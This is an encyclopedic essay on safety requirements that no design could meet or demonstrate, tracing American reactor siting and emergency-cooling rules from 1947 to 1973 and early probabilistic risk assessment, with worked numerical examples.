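# Impossible safety requirements in history: technologies that were ended and standards that were relaxed

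## What makes a safety requirement impossible, and what can give way

A safety requirement is a condition on harm, or on the risk of harm, that a technology must satisfy before anyone may build, sell or use it. Engineers can meet most requirements with some money and effort, for example by fitting a relief valve to a boiler. But occasionally a legislature or regulator writes a requirement that no available design can meet, or that nobody can prove a design meets. Since the Second World War this has happened with reactors, aircraft, munitions, food additives, flight software and car engines. People stopped developing or using some of these technologies. In other cases, the authorities rewrote the requirement or engineers found a design that passed.

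In each case, at most two of these three statements can be true: the requirement is binding, no design meets it, and the technology goes ahead. If the requirement is binding and no design meets it, the technology stops. If no design meets it and the technology goes ahead anyway, the requirement was not binding, because someone relaxed it, waived it or did not enforce it. If the requirement is binding and the technology goes ahead, some design must meet it. Governments can postpone the choice with temporary permits and exemptions, but an exemption relaxes the requirement for as long as it lasts.

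The plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, reached this deadlock early in the Cold War. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that a distance rule from the government's safety advisers proved unworkable even on that isolated site. The advisers wanted "foolproof" devices instead, but General Electric never found any, and the country needed the plutonium.

A requirement that is only an aspiration creates no such deadlock. Sweden may never achieve Vision Zero, its goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic, but it does not close its roads when someone dies on them. *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) considers the objection that an unattainable goal is useless for choosing means, and still cautiously defends such goals. That defense does not extend to license conditions, because a plant that fails to meet one is not allowed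 to operate.

### What "impossible" can mean

People call a requirement impossible in at least three situations. In the first, no physical design can comply, as with a rule that a kitchen knife must slice raw meat but be unable to cut a hand. In the second, a design can comply only by defeating its own purpose. A shipbuilder could make a ferry that floats with every compartment flooded by filling the hull with foam, but it would have no room for passengers. In the third, a design may comply, but nobody can demonstrate it, which here means giving a regulator evidence that it accepts. A locksmith who must prove that fewer than one lock in a billion will jam may already make locks that reliable, but cannot prove it after selling only ten thousand.

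People often blur the line between what is physically impossible and what costs too much. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg combined the two in *Science and Its Limits*, a mid-1980s essay, where he observed that perfect technical fixes, such as a crash-proof car or a reactor with no risk at all, seldom exist, or at least not at an affordable price. Judgments about what is possible or affordable also become outdated. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the US Supreme Court found that Congress had written the Clean Air Amendments of 1970 to make polluters develop controls that might look infeasible at the time, and that a state could knowingly choose to require such controls and lose an industry that couldn't develop them.

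Experts disagree about what is feasible even at a single point in time. Resources' *Environmental Rule Making in Action* describes wide disagreement over whether a new pollution control is commercially feasible, partly because equipment that works in one climate or with one raw material may not work at all with another. Claims that a requirement is impossible because of cost therefore deserve more suspicion than claims based on physics, particularly when they come from the company that would have to pay.

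Difficulties in showing that a requirement has been met are less familiar, and they are severe for very rare accidents. Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, used "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident, estimated at one in ten million per reactor per year. Measuring that rate directly would take perhaps 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years, and we would expect only one accident in those ten million reactor-years.

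Low doses of radiation raise the same problem. By Weinberg's figures, an experimenter would need about eight billion mice to establish, at 95 percent confidence, whether 150 millirems raises the mutation rate by half a percent. Even a very large experiment that found no effect would leave some probability that one exists, so no finite experiment can prove anything totally harmless.

If accidents happen at a true rate of *p* per year, the chance of seeing none in *N* years is about e^(−*pN*). After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, the world's light-water reactors (the common type, cooled by ordinary water) ran for about 1,500 reactor-years without another core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. *Science and Its Limits* calculates that if the true rate had been one in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing no core melt in that time would have been 22 percent,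 so the record supports a lower rate with only 78 percent confidence. To reach 95 percent, *pN* must be about 3. Confirming a limit of one failure in 10,000 years therefore takes about 30,000 years of operation without a failure, and confirming a limit of one in a billion years takes about three billion. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), that standard statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing for software on which lives depend.

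Instead of waiting, analysts can calculate the risk. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how often each occurs and what harm it does. They often have good data on valves and pumps, but they have no proof that the list is complete. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the general point that a calculated probability is the probability of the outcome given that the argument behind the calculation is sound.

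Suppose, for illustration, that a calculation puts the probability of an accident at one in a billion per year. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and that the true probability in that case is one in a thousand per year. The overall probability is then 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻³, or about one in a million per year. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so reducing the calculated figure further would change the total very little.

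When the evidence can't settle whether an exposure is safe, the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration used to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe without clear proof of a safe level, and it set limits at the lowest level that industry could feasibly reach. In the 1980 benzene case (reproduced by Justia), the lead opinion of the Supreme Court shifted the burden to the agency, which first had to show a significant risk, because "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Uncertainty about low doses of benzene, which had counted against the industry, then counted against the regulation.

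### Deterministic and probabilistic requirements

A deterministic requirement forbids a named event or requires a plant to withstand a listed accident, however improbable the event or accident is. A probabilistic requirement limits the frequency or probability of a harm to below a stated number. A hypothetical dam shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose the law says that a dam must survive "the largest credible flood", and the engineers and the regulator agree that this means 5,000 cubic meters per second. The engineers build a spillway that can carry that flow, an inspector checks the calculations, and the dam passes without anyone having to estimate how often a larger flood might come.

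Now suppose the law instead allows the dam to fail at most once in 10,000 years. The engineers must estimate the frequency of everything that could destroy it. They find that floods above 5,000 cubic meters per second come once in 20,000 years, and that a jammed gate during a smaller flood would bring the dam down once in 15,000 years. Together these give one failure in about 8,600 years, so the same dam does not pass. Conversely, the dam would fail the deterministic rule as soon as a hydrologist persuaded the regulator that a flood of 8,000 cubic meters per second is credible, even if such a flood comes once in a million years.

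Calling an accident "credible" involves an unstated judgment about its probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledged this in a white paper, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), which splits risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Deterministic analysis explicitly answers only the first and last. It accounts for likelihood through "implied, but unquantified" choices about which accidents to consider. In reactor design, Bartel explains, a loss of outside electric power counted as credible and a meteor strike did not. Goumri's *Making the accident hypothetical* (2022) reports that Clifford Beck, a physicist at the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), said in 1959 that nobody could define a credible accident objectively.

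For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams around the "probable maximum precipitation", defined as the greatest rainfall physically possible at a site. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling case that rainfall has an upper bound and noted that storms have exceeded the supposed maxima. It recommended redefining the term as a depth of rain with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded. Someone must then choose that probability. The country has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, so a probability of one in 10,000 per year would mean roughly two catastrophic failures a year, which the committee thought society would probably reject. Rainfall records cover only decades to about a century, while the storms in question come once in 10,000 to 10 million years.

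Each form of requirement therefore becomes impossible in its own way. A requirement that an accident never happen tends to be physically impossible to meet. Goumri reports that at a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva, a representative of the AEC's reactor safety advisers said that "absolute safety is not possible" and that the real aim was an acceptable calculated risk. A numerical limit above zero avoids this problem because the law accepts the remaining risk. But someone must then show that a design stays below the limit, and for rare disasters nobody can do so by observation. For this reason, the NRC paper did not let decisions rest solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, citing doubts about completeness. A deterministic list of accidents is easier to check than either, but it provides little information about accidents that are not on it.

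### Three ways to relax a requirement

Relaxing a requirement means changing its number, form or scope so that designs that failed it can pass. A change of number is the easiest to see. If the law is changed to let the invented dam fail once in 5,000 years instead of once in 10,000, the dam passes with no change to its structure.

A change in a requirement's form is harder to judge because the old and new versions can't be compared on the same scale. The regulator may replace "never" with a probability, or a result with a procedure. In the NRC's parachute example, a rule that the parachute must open above 5,000 feet specifies the result and leaves the method to the maker. A rule that requires a certain type of rip-cord specifies a procedure, and a maker can follow it exactly without anyone knowing how often the parachute will open. Regulators sometimes have a legitimate reason to prefer procedures,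 because a rule about results needs something to measure or calculate, and the NRC concedes that this may not be feasible for some applications.

A regulator can also change the form of a requirement without amending its wording, by starting to accept a calculation where it once expected a test. The applicant then has to follow an approved method of calculation, which is a procedure. A change of form does not always relax a requirement. The invented dam passed the deterministic rule but failed the probabilistic one, so switching to the probabilistic rule made the law stricter for its owner.

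A change of scope keeps the standard but changes who may use the technology, where and when. A government can confine a hazard to empty country, to trained operators or to the sea, as the United States did with the sonic boom when it banned supersonic airliners over land. It can also postpone the deadline for compliance. The Clean Air Act, as described in FindLaw's text of *Union Electric*, provided several such forms of relief. A state could grant a polluter a variance, and the Environmental Protection Agency could allow two more years if it found, among other conditions, that a source had no feasible way to comply. Changes of scope are politically convenient because the limit stays in law. They can also be sound if the harm depends on place or time.

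### Did the requirement end the program?

A safety requirement ended a program only if it was formally in force, designs failed it or were not shown to meet it, and the program would have survived without it. A strict rule and a cancellation in the same decade are not enough to show that the rule caused the cancellation.

A requirement is formally in force when it appears in a statute, a regulation, a license condition or a binding contract. Fear of a future rule and private warnings from officials can also stop investment, but neither is a requirement that a design has failed. This distinction matters for the reactor that Consolidated Edison proposed for Queens, New York, which the company withdrew before the AEC had ruled on it. Requiring that designs have failed also excludes programs that ended while a strict rule was in force but before any design was far enough along to judge.

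Whether the program would have survived without the requirement is by far the hardest question to settle, because most large programs end for several reasons at once. Three Mile Island's wrecked second reactor is typical. Goumri attributes the decision not to replace it to the expense of new NRC requirements, the damaged image of nuclear power and a slump in demand for electricity. If the slump alone would have been enough to prevent a replacement, removing the requirements would have changed nothing.

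The causes are also hard to separate. A safety requirement can add weight or years of delay, which raises the cost, and cost then becomes the official reason for cancellation. Or a sponsor who has lost interest stops paying for tests that might have shown compliance, and the design fails a requirement that a better-funded team could have met. People who explain a cancellation afterward often have a stake in the explanation. A company, for example, may prefer to blame a regulator rather than its own sales forecast.

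Comparisons offer limited evidence of whether a safety requirement ended a technology. If the same technology also failed in a country without the requirement, or in a military service exempt from it, the requirement was probably not decisive. If sponsors returned soon after a regulator relaxed the requirement, it probably was decisive. But countries differ in more than their safety rules, and a technology may return because it has become cheaper. Documents from before the cancellation are better evidence than memoirs. For many programs, a careful historian can say only that the requirement was one of several causes.

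## Substituted safeguards in reactor siting, 1947 to 1973

From 1947 on, American regulators tried to ensure that a reactor accident would not expose people nearby to dangerous radiation. They never found a way to guarantee this, and by 1973 they had twice changed the safeguard they mainly relied on, first from distance to a sealed building, and then to pumps and pipes that would cool the fuel in an emergency.

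The hazard comes from heat that operators cannot switch off. A reactor makes power by splitting uranium atoms, and control rods can quickly stop the splitting by absorbing neutrons. But the fragments of the split atoms, called fission products, are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), an NRC-sponsored history of reactor regulation, puts this decay heat at no more than about 7 percent of the reactor's previous output, peaking at shutdown. In a plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is up to about 210 megawatts. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless something else cools it.

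A melting core releases fission products that the fuel pellets and their metal tubes (cladding) normally contain. In *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, an AEC document, DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962) assumed that a melted core would release all of its noble gases, half of its iodine and other halogens, and 1 percent of its solids into the reactor building, or about 15 percent of the fission products' radioactivity. Iodine dominated their results at longer distances because people inhale it and it collects in the thyroid.

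### Distance

In 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. The committee wanted empty land around each reactor, and Bartel gives its formula:

exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The B reactor at Hanford produced 250 megawatts (250,000 kilowatts) of heat. The square root of 250,000 is 500, and dividing by 100 gives 5, so nobody should have lived within 5 miles. A modern plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, and about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would need a radius of 17.3 miles. A circle of that radius covers about 940 square miles, roughly three times the land area of New York City.

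The committee defended the formula by saying that people then knew too little about reactors for it to recommend letting anyone settle closer. An AEC veteran later called the formula very conservative and, for the reactors operating by then, very unrealistic.

The distance rule failed at Hanford almost immediately, because the circles the committee drew around the site's reactors crossed the reservation boundary. The committee also considered these the least safe of the AEC's reactors, because they had developed problems that the emergency shutdown systems had not been designed for. Hanford did not have the "foolproof" devices that were to replace distance, or any equivalent safeguard, but the reactors kept running. The government's advisers would not endorse this risk, but they had no power to stop the government from accepting it.

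### Containment in place of distance

Commercial power companies had a different reason to resist the distance rule. They wanted to build near their customers because long transmission lines are expensive. Designers offered them containment, a sealed shell around the reactor. General Electric put one around a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany. The first commercial plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, also had one. Walker lists only a few later American reactors without containment, including a plutonium plant at Hanford.

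Nobody knew how many miles of distance a containment could replace. In 1959 the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) drafted siting rules that still gave distance the most weight. The industry and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee, objected. The statement published with the AEC's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962) describes widespread complaints that a worked example with specific numbers left too little room to substitute engineering for isolation. The AEC moved the example into the separate document by DiNunno and colleagues. It kept its policy of locating reactors away from dense populations, but told applicants they were "free and indeed encouraged" to argue from other considerations.

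Under the new criteria, an applicant assumed a major accident, usually a core melt inside a containment that held, and calculated the doses outside. The results determined three distances:

- The exclusion area, where normally nobody could live, had to be large enough that a person who stood at its edge for two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 25 rem was the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers.)
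- The low population zone had to be large enough to keep a person at its outer edge below the same doses while the entire radioactive cloud passed. People could live inside it if the authorities could evacuate or otherwise protect them.
- The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far away as the outer edge of the low population zone.

For a reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat, Teller's formula gives an exclusion radius of 12.2 miles. For the same reactor, DiNunno and colleagues calculated an exclusion radius of 0.88 miles, a low population zone extending 13.3 miles and a distance to the nearest town of 17.7 miles. The low population zone reached about as far as Teller's exclusion radius, but people could live in most of it. The area that had to be empty shrank by a factor of about 190.

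The paper's assumptions allow a rough estimate of what the public gained and lost. It assumed that the containment would leak 0.1 percent of its contents per day. At that rate, only about one part in 12,000 of the airborne radioactivity would escape in the first two hours, and only about 1 percent of the iodine-131 would escape before it decayed. In the paper's weather model, inhaled doses fall with distance to the power of 1.5, so a person at 12.2 miles, the distance under Teller's rule, inhales about 50 times less than a person at 0.88 miles. A working containment therefore reduces the dose by more than the shorter distance increases it. If the containment fails, the person at 0.88 miles inhales about 50 times as much as they would have at Teller's distance.

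The exchange therefore gave more protection against accidents that left the containment intact and less against accidents that broke it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) knew this. DiNunno and colleagues warned that if the containment failed at the outset, the consequences would grow by "many orders of magnitude". The AEC explained that it had added the distance to the nearest town partly because accidents worse than the assumed one were conceivable, and because it might not be feasible to protect the people of a large city in time.

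In other respects the calculation was cautious. It assumed a steady wind in one direction and ignored sprays and filters, which could cut the release by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. But DiNunno and colleagues had designed it to give distances roughly in line with those the AEC already accepted, so it was not an independent test of whether existing sites were safe. Even so, some approved reactors fell short of the calculated distances. Consolidated Edison's Indian Point reactor, north of New York City, needed an exclusion radius of 0.48 miles and had 0.30.

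### Ravenswood and Edgar

In December 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build a reactor at Ravenswood, on the East River in Queens, about a mile and a half from Central Park. The application tested how far engineering could replace distance. At 1,000 megawatts of electricity, the reactor would have been the largest power reactor in the world. Walker reports that the company's main reason was the cost of transmission, which was $3 million a mile in the city because many lines had to run underground. The company also wanted to avoid more air pollution and to protect itself against coal strikes.

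For a reactor of this power, the AEC's sample calculation gave an exclusion radius of 1 mile, a low population zone of 16.5 miles and a distance to the nearest large town of 21.5 miles. The site measured 675 by 550 feet. About 28,000 people lived or worked within half a mile of it by day, and five million within five miles, so the application depended entirely on engineered safeguards.

The company proposed a double containment of two quarter-inch steel shells, set two feet apart with porous concrete between them and enclosed in five and a half feet of reinforced concrete. Pumps would keep the gap below atmospheric pressure and return any leaking gas to the interior. While the application was pending, Time magazine also described reservoirs above the reactor that would release neutron-absorbing water if the pressure vessel ruptured. Harland Forbes, the company's chairman, told the magazine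 that the plant was "the ultimate in safety". The company maintained that no radioactivity would escape even if all the cooling water was lost and the whole core melted.

Local opposition grew quickly. In February 1963 some 250 to 300 people came through sleet and snow to a meeting in a Queens church, where they applauded every speaker who opposed the plant. In April David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told a congressional committee that he would not dream of living in Queens if it had a large reactor. Forbes told the same committee that the public had come to accept nuclear plants as a matter of course. A city councilman introduced a bill to ban industrial reactors from New York, although Glenn Seaborg, then the AEC's chairman, suggested that only the federal government could decide the matter.

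Meanwhile the AEC's regulatory staff had begun its review with the containment, because reviewing the rest of the plant would be pointless if the containment was unsound. Walker describes computer studies in which the design exceeded the dose limits even when every safety feature worked as planned. In a draft report, the staff wrote that the problem of demonstrating a guaranteed, essentially zero release "appears overwhelming". Members of the advisory committee saw many ways radioactivity could bypass the double containment, and thought even a very small release might be intolerable at such a site.

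A better filter or a tighter shell might have brought the calculated doses below the limits. But with millions of people nearby, the staff also wanted a guarantee of almost no release, and no company had the operating experience to support one. The staff did not rule out that another design might work.

Consolidated Edison withdrew the application on 3 January 1964. Forbes told Seaborg that the company could buy hydroelectric power from Canada on good terms. The *New York Times* put the Canadian price at 5 to 6 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, against 6.5 to 7 for Ravenswood. The Canadian price covered delivery only to the edge of the company's territory in Westchester County. It left out the cost of new lines into the city, which the company had given as its reason for building in Queens. A member of the advisory committee noticed the contradiction.

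The Canadian deal was more than a pretext, however. The company had been negotiating it in 1963 and had said it would postpone all new plants, including Ravenswood, if the talks succeeded. Walker concludes that the AEC's private doubts undoubtedly played a major role in the withdrawal, and perhaps a decisive one. That seems right to us only as a judgment about motives, since the AEC never ruled on the application. The company remained interested in nuclear power, and in November 1965 it announced a second reactor at Indian Point, 24 miles from the city.

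Boston Edison tried next, telling the AEC in January 1965 that it wanted to build a 600-megawatt reactor at its Edgar site in Weymouth, Massachusetts, about nine miles from the center of Boston. A million people lived within ten miles of the site. This time the regulatory staff asked the commissioners for an explicit policy against reactors in large cities until the industry had more experience with the new safety systems. The staff thought this would take about ten years.

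The industry held that a plant is either safe or it isn't. Forbes had said the same of Ravenswood, regardless of whether an accident would affect 500 people or five million. A Westinghouse manager later argued that safety matters as much at a remote plant as in a city. The staff replied that authorities can evacuate thousands of people far more easily than millions, and that a small release in the countryside may disperse before it reaches many people. In our view, the staff's argument is stronger, because Forbes's point would hold only if the chance of a release were zero, and nobody could show that it was.

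The commissioners refused to adopt the ban anyway. They wanted to keep their options open while orders for reactors were growing, and a ban would have implied that reactors had not been shown to be safe. But declaring reactors safe enough for cities would also have been awkward, because the AEC was asking Congress to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which gave reactor owners government insurance against accident claims.

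The licensing staff enforced an unwritten limit on the population near reactors. In January 1966 Richard Doan, the head of reactor licensing, told Boston Edison that his staff would not approve the Edgar site until the industry had more operating experience. He remarked that nobody at the agency wanted to say officially that cities were off limits. The company moved its plant to Plymouth. The staff then treated the population around Indian Point as an informal ceiling, and later used a similar site at Zion, Illinois, in the same way. In effect, the staff withdrew some of the freedom in choosing sites that the 1962 criteria had offered.

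### Doubts about containment

Containment had justified moving reactors closer to people, but in the mid-1960s the advisory committee began to doubt that it would hold. The committee first worried about the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core and its cooling water. Designers had planned no safeguards against a burst vessel because they considered such a failure not credible. In 1965, while the committee was reviewing a second reactor at Dresden, Illinois, David Okrent, a physicist on the committee, pressed the companies on what would happen if a vessel burst. A General Electric representative conceded that the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

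On 24 November 1965 the committee wrote to Seaborg. As Walker recounts, it called the probability of a major rupture very low, but asked for better fabrication and inspection of vessels. It also asked for plants that would keep the core cool and trap most of the fission products even if a vessel burst. Industry representatives were indignant, and one complained that companies always had to prove things while the committee could "just think, opine". A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made the vessels, said the possibility of massive failure was now zero.

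The AEC acted on only half of the letter. In 1967 it issued detailed criteria for making and inspecting vessels, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers adopted some of them in its code. By July 1968 the committee saw substantial progress on quality but had much less to report on plants that could survive a burst. The regulators had made a burst less likely, probably much less likely, but had not restored the containment's ability to cope with one.

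A core melt posed the same difficulty and was more likely. Specialists were confident that the containment of older, smaller reactors would hold even if molten fuel melted through the pressure vessel. Newer reactors produced more decay heat, and their manufacturers had not enlarged the containments in proportion. In these reactors, the fuel might melt through the concrete floor and into the ground, which engineers called the "China syndrome". The fuel might also react with water and cause an explosion that broke the containment.

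The issue became pressing in the summer of 1966, during the reviews of a third reactor at Dresden and the second at Indian Point. Neither manufacturer could confidently predict how its plant would perform if the core melted. General Electric added a core-flooding system to its emergency cooling. Westinghouse proposed a "core catcher", a water-cooled steel tank to intercept molten fuel, but did not consider it a proven safeguard and relied mainly on preventing the melt.

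The advisory committee approved both plants and drafted a strongly worded letter calling for research and new designs that would let a reactor withstand a core melt even if emergency cooling failed. The committee wanted this work to be well advanced within two years. On 8 September 1966 the commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back, because they feared public misunderstanding and harm to the industry. Some members protested that they had agreed to the two plants only on the understanding that the letter would be sent. The committee agreed to withhold it, and the AEC appointed a task force.

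A month later, part of the core melted at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a small experimental plant cooled by liquid sodium. Two pieces of zirconium had broken loose and blocked the flow of sodium to two fuel assemblies. Designers had installed the zirconium to spread out molten fuel after an accident. Little radioactivity escaped from the core. The accident showed that a device added for safety could cause a melt, but it proved little about the large water-cooled reactors, because their design was so different.

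William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chaired the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. According to Walker, their October 1967 report was the first official public acknowledgment that a loss of cooling water could lead to a breach of containment. The task force wrote that current knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that the containment would hold if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted. But it considered existing cooling systems reliable enough to prevent a meltdown, and recommended only a small effort on designs that could survive one.

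Ergen and a minority of the members thought many of these conclusions were judgments rather than established facts. The AEC's regulatory staff agreed with most of the report but found the test data on emergency cooling inadequate. The advisory committee had asked for information about new designs and complained that it had learned little about them.

The 1962 criteria treated a core melt as an accident that the containment would confine, but now the containment would probably fail if emergency cooling failed. Suppose, for illustration, that emergency cooling fails in one of every 1,000 accidents in which it is needed, and that the containment independently fails in one of every 100. Both then fail in one of every 100,000 such accidents. If the containment instead always fails when the cooling does, it adds no protection, and a large release follows in one of every 1,000.

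Containment had already become less protective as manufacturers built larger reactors, and the reviews of 1966 revealed the loss. The AEC therefore did not give up a working containment in exchange for better emergency cooling. Improved cooling recovered some of the protection by making a meltdown less likely, but nobody had measured how reliable the cooling was, so nobody knew whether it recovered all of the protection.

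### Emergency cooling

Industry representatives told the AEC in 1968 that their designs were safe without further major research, and that the agency spent too much on very unlikely accidents. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on safety research, objected to the standard assumption that the largest pipe would break completely in an instant, saying that "things don't break that way". General Electric suggested that better emergency cooling might justify cutting back on equipment for limiting the consequences of an accident. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, rejected this, saying that plants needed both kinds of protection until the chance of a major accident was negligible.

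The advisory committee based its case on the lack of tests. Its executive secretary, Raymond Fraley, wrote in 1967 that it was hard to say how much safety margin current plants had, if any, because nobody had fully tested their safety systems under the conditions of a major accident. The AEC was building a reactor in Idaho to run such tests, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT). It had hoped to have LOFT ready by 1965, but by early 1970 it expected the main nuclear tests no sooner than late 1974. Walker attributes the delay to poor management by the contractor, a redesign to focus on emergency cooling, strict quality standards and tight budgets. The AEC also gave priority to reactors that would breed their own fuel, and its annual spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million.

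In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran small-scale experiments in which they heated a mock core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. High steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The mock core was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. It also had one cooling loop instead of the two to four in a commercial plant, which made it easier for the water to bypass the core. The experiments therefore did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. But engineers' methods for predicting how their systems would perform had not predicted this result, and the safety claims for commercial plants relied on the same methods.

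Manufacturers held that the cladding around the fuel would survive below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. Oak Ridge researchers found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or after 35 minutes at 1,950. Brittle cladding can shatter, and if the core then collapses, there may be no channels left for water to flow through.

The AEC tried to keep these results inside the agency, but the *Washington Post* reported the Idaho tests on its front page in May 1971. On 19 June the AEC issued interim criteria. In a calculated loss-of-coolant accident, the cladding could not exceed 2,300 degrees, and no more than 1 percent of it could react with water or steam. Manufacturers had to assume that all the emergency water injected during the initial loss of coolant would be wasted, as it had been in the Idaho tests. To comply, some plants would have to reduce power, by an estimated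 7 or 8 percent at Turkey Point in Florida and 2 percent at the new Indian Point reactor. Reactors licensed before 1968 had until July 1974 to make improvements.

These criteria were stricter than what the manufacturers had considered necessary, and the AEC's regulatory staff regarded them as a conservative use of what was known. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, thought them too conservative, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, thought them far too weak. The Union argued that the computer programs were inadequate, that 2,300 degrees was too hot, and that the AEC had taken for granted that the core would keep its shape. Some of the AEC's own experts had similar doubts. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, reported his staff's concern that the temperature limit would not always prevent the cladding from becoming brittle.

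Walker judges that the AEC rushed out the criteria mainly for political reasons. It faced congressional hearings on licensing delays and wanted to reassure the boards that decided on individual licenses, but it failed to do so. In December 1971 the board for the second Indian Point reactor announced that uncertainties about emergency cooling left it without enough information to grant an operating license.

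The AEC opened public hearings on its emergency cooling criteria in January 1972, and its own specialists, the manufacturers and the Union of Concerned Scientists argued over them into the following year. During this period the AEC also began the Reactor Safety Study to estimate how often serious reactor accidents would happen. At the end of 1973 it adopted a final rule that lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and added a limit on how much of the cladding's thickness could oxidize. These limits gave more margin against brittle cladding, but applicants still demonstrated compliance by computer calculation, and nobody had yet tested emergency cooling in a nuclear reactor that had lost its coolant.

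## Nuclear licensing rewritten in probabilities

The emergency cooling rule of 1973 was deterministic, and so was the list of "credible" accidents that American engineers designed whole plants around. Bartel's examples include a major rupture of the cooling system, the ejection of a control rod and the stoppage of a main pump.

Leaving an accident off the list meant judging, without saying so, that it was improbable enough to ignore. The omitted accidents then counted as zero risk, however many there were. Suppose engineers dismiss 100 kinds of accident because each would happen only once in a million years. Together, these accidents would happen once in 10,000 years, which the engineers might not have dismissed.

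### Early attempts to calculate the risk

In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford works wrote a memorandum titled "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster". The director saw a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, and proposed to estimate the probability of each link and combine them. Eight months later the company realized this method could not give realistic results. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, their records of past failures did not suit the method, and the statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. General Electric went on studying how often individual components failed, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they had failed to build a working model.

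The AEC's 1957 report on reactor accidents, WASH-740, estimated alarming consequences for the worst case but offered only expert guesses about its probability. Some experts refused to guess because they thought the probability was unknowable and did not want to suggest otherwise. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pressed for an update, and one member expected newer containments and safety systems to improve the result. But reactors had also grown larger, and the update estimated much worse consequences.

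The AEC then hired a California firm, Research Planning Corporation, to estimate the probability of an accident with these consequences. The firm's estimates ranged from one catastrophic accident in 100 million years of operation to one in 10 quadrillion years. The longer period is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC recognized that the figures were absurdly optimistic. It came to see that a major source of the error was common causes, in which one event or mistake produces several failures at once. It decided not to publish the update.

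### Farmer's curve, event trees and fault trees

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed to stop dividing accidents into credible and incredible ones. He drew a graph with the amount of radioactive iodine released on one axis and the frequency of the release on the other, and drew a sloping line across it. Engineers would plot each possible accident as a point, and the design would be acceptable if the points lay below the line. A design could therefore be acceptable even if a very large release was possible, as long as that release was rare enough.

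On logarithmic axes, Farmer's line had a slope of about −1.5:

permitted frequency ∝ (size of release)^(−1.5)

A release ten times as large therefore had to be about 32 times as rare, and one 100 times as large, 1,000 times as rare. With a slope of −1, one large release would have counted the same as ten releases a tenth of its size, but with Farmer's steeper slope, the large release counted as worse. The method assessed accidents one at a time, however, and a plant with 50 points just below the line could be more dangerous than one with a single point just above it, so later analysts added the frequencies together.

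To plot the points, engineers needed the frequencies that General Electric had failed to calculate, and they used two kinds of diagram to work them out. An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could follow, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backward to its possible causes. If two parts must both fail to cause it, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided that the failures are independent. If either failure is enough, the analyst adds them, which is nearly exact for small probabilities.

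Take an invented plant in which a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The plant has two emergency pumps, and either one can cool the core. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. The fault tree for emergency cooling multiplies 1/100 by 1/100, so cooling fails one time in 10,000. The containment fails in one of every 100 core melts. Following the event tree to its worst outcome gives

10⁻³ per year × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per year,

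or one large release in a billion years.

Now suppose the same crew services both pumps, and one pump failure in ten comes from a mistake the crew makes on both. The pumps then fail together about 1.1 times in 1,000, 11 times as often as before. Finally, suppose an earthquake that strikes once in 100,000 years breaks the pipe, disables both pumps and cracks the containment.

| Assumption | Core melt | Core melt with failed containment |
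|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | once in 10 million years | once in a billion years |
| Shared mistake in pump maintenance | once in about 930,000 years | once in about 93 million years |
| Shared mistake and earthquake | once in about 90,000 years | once in about 100,000 years |

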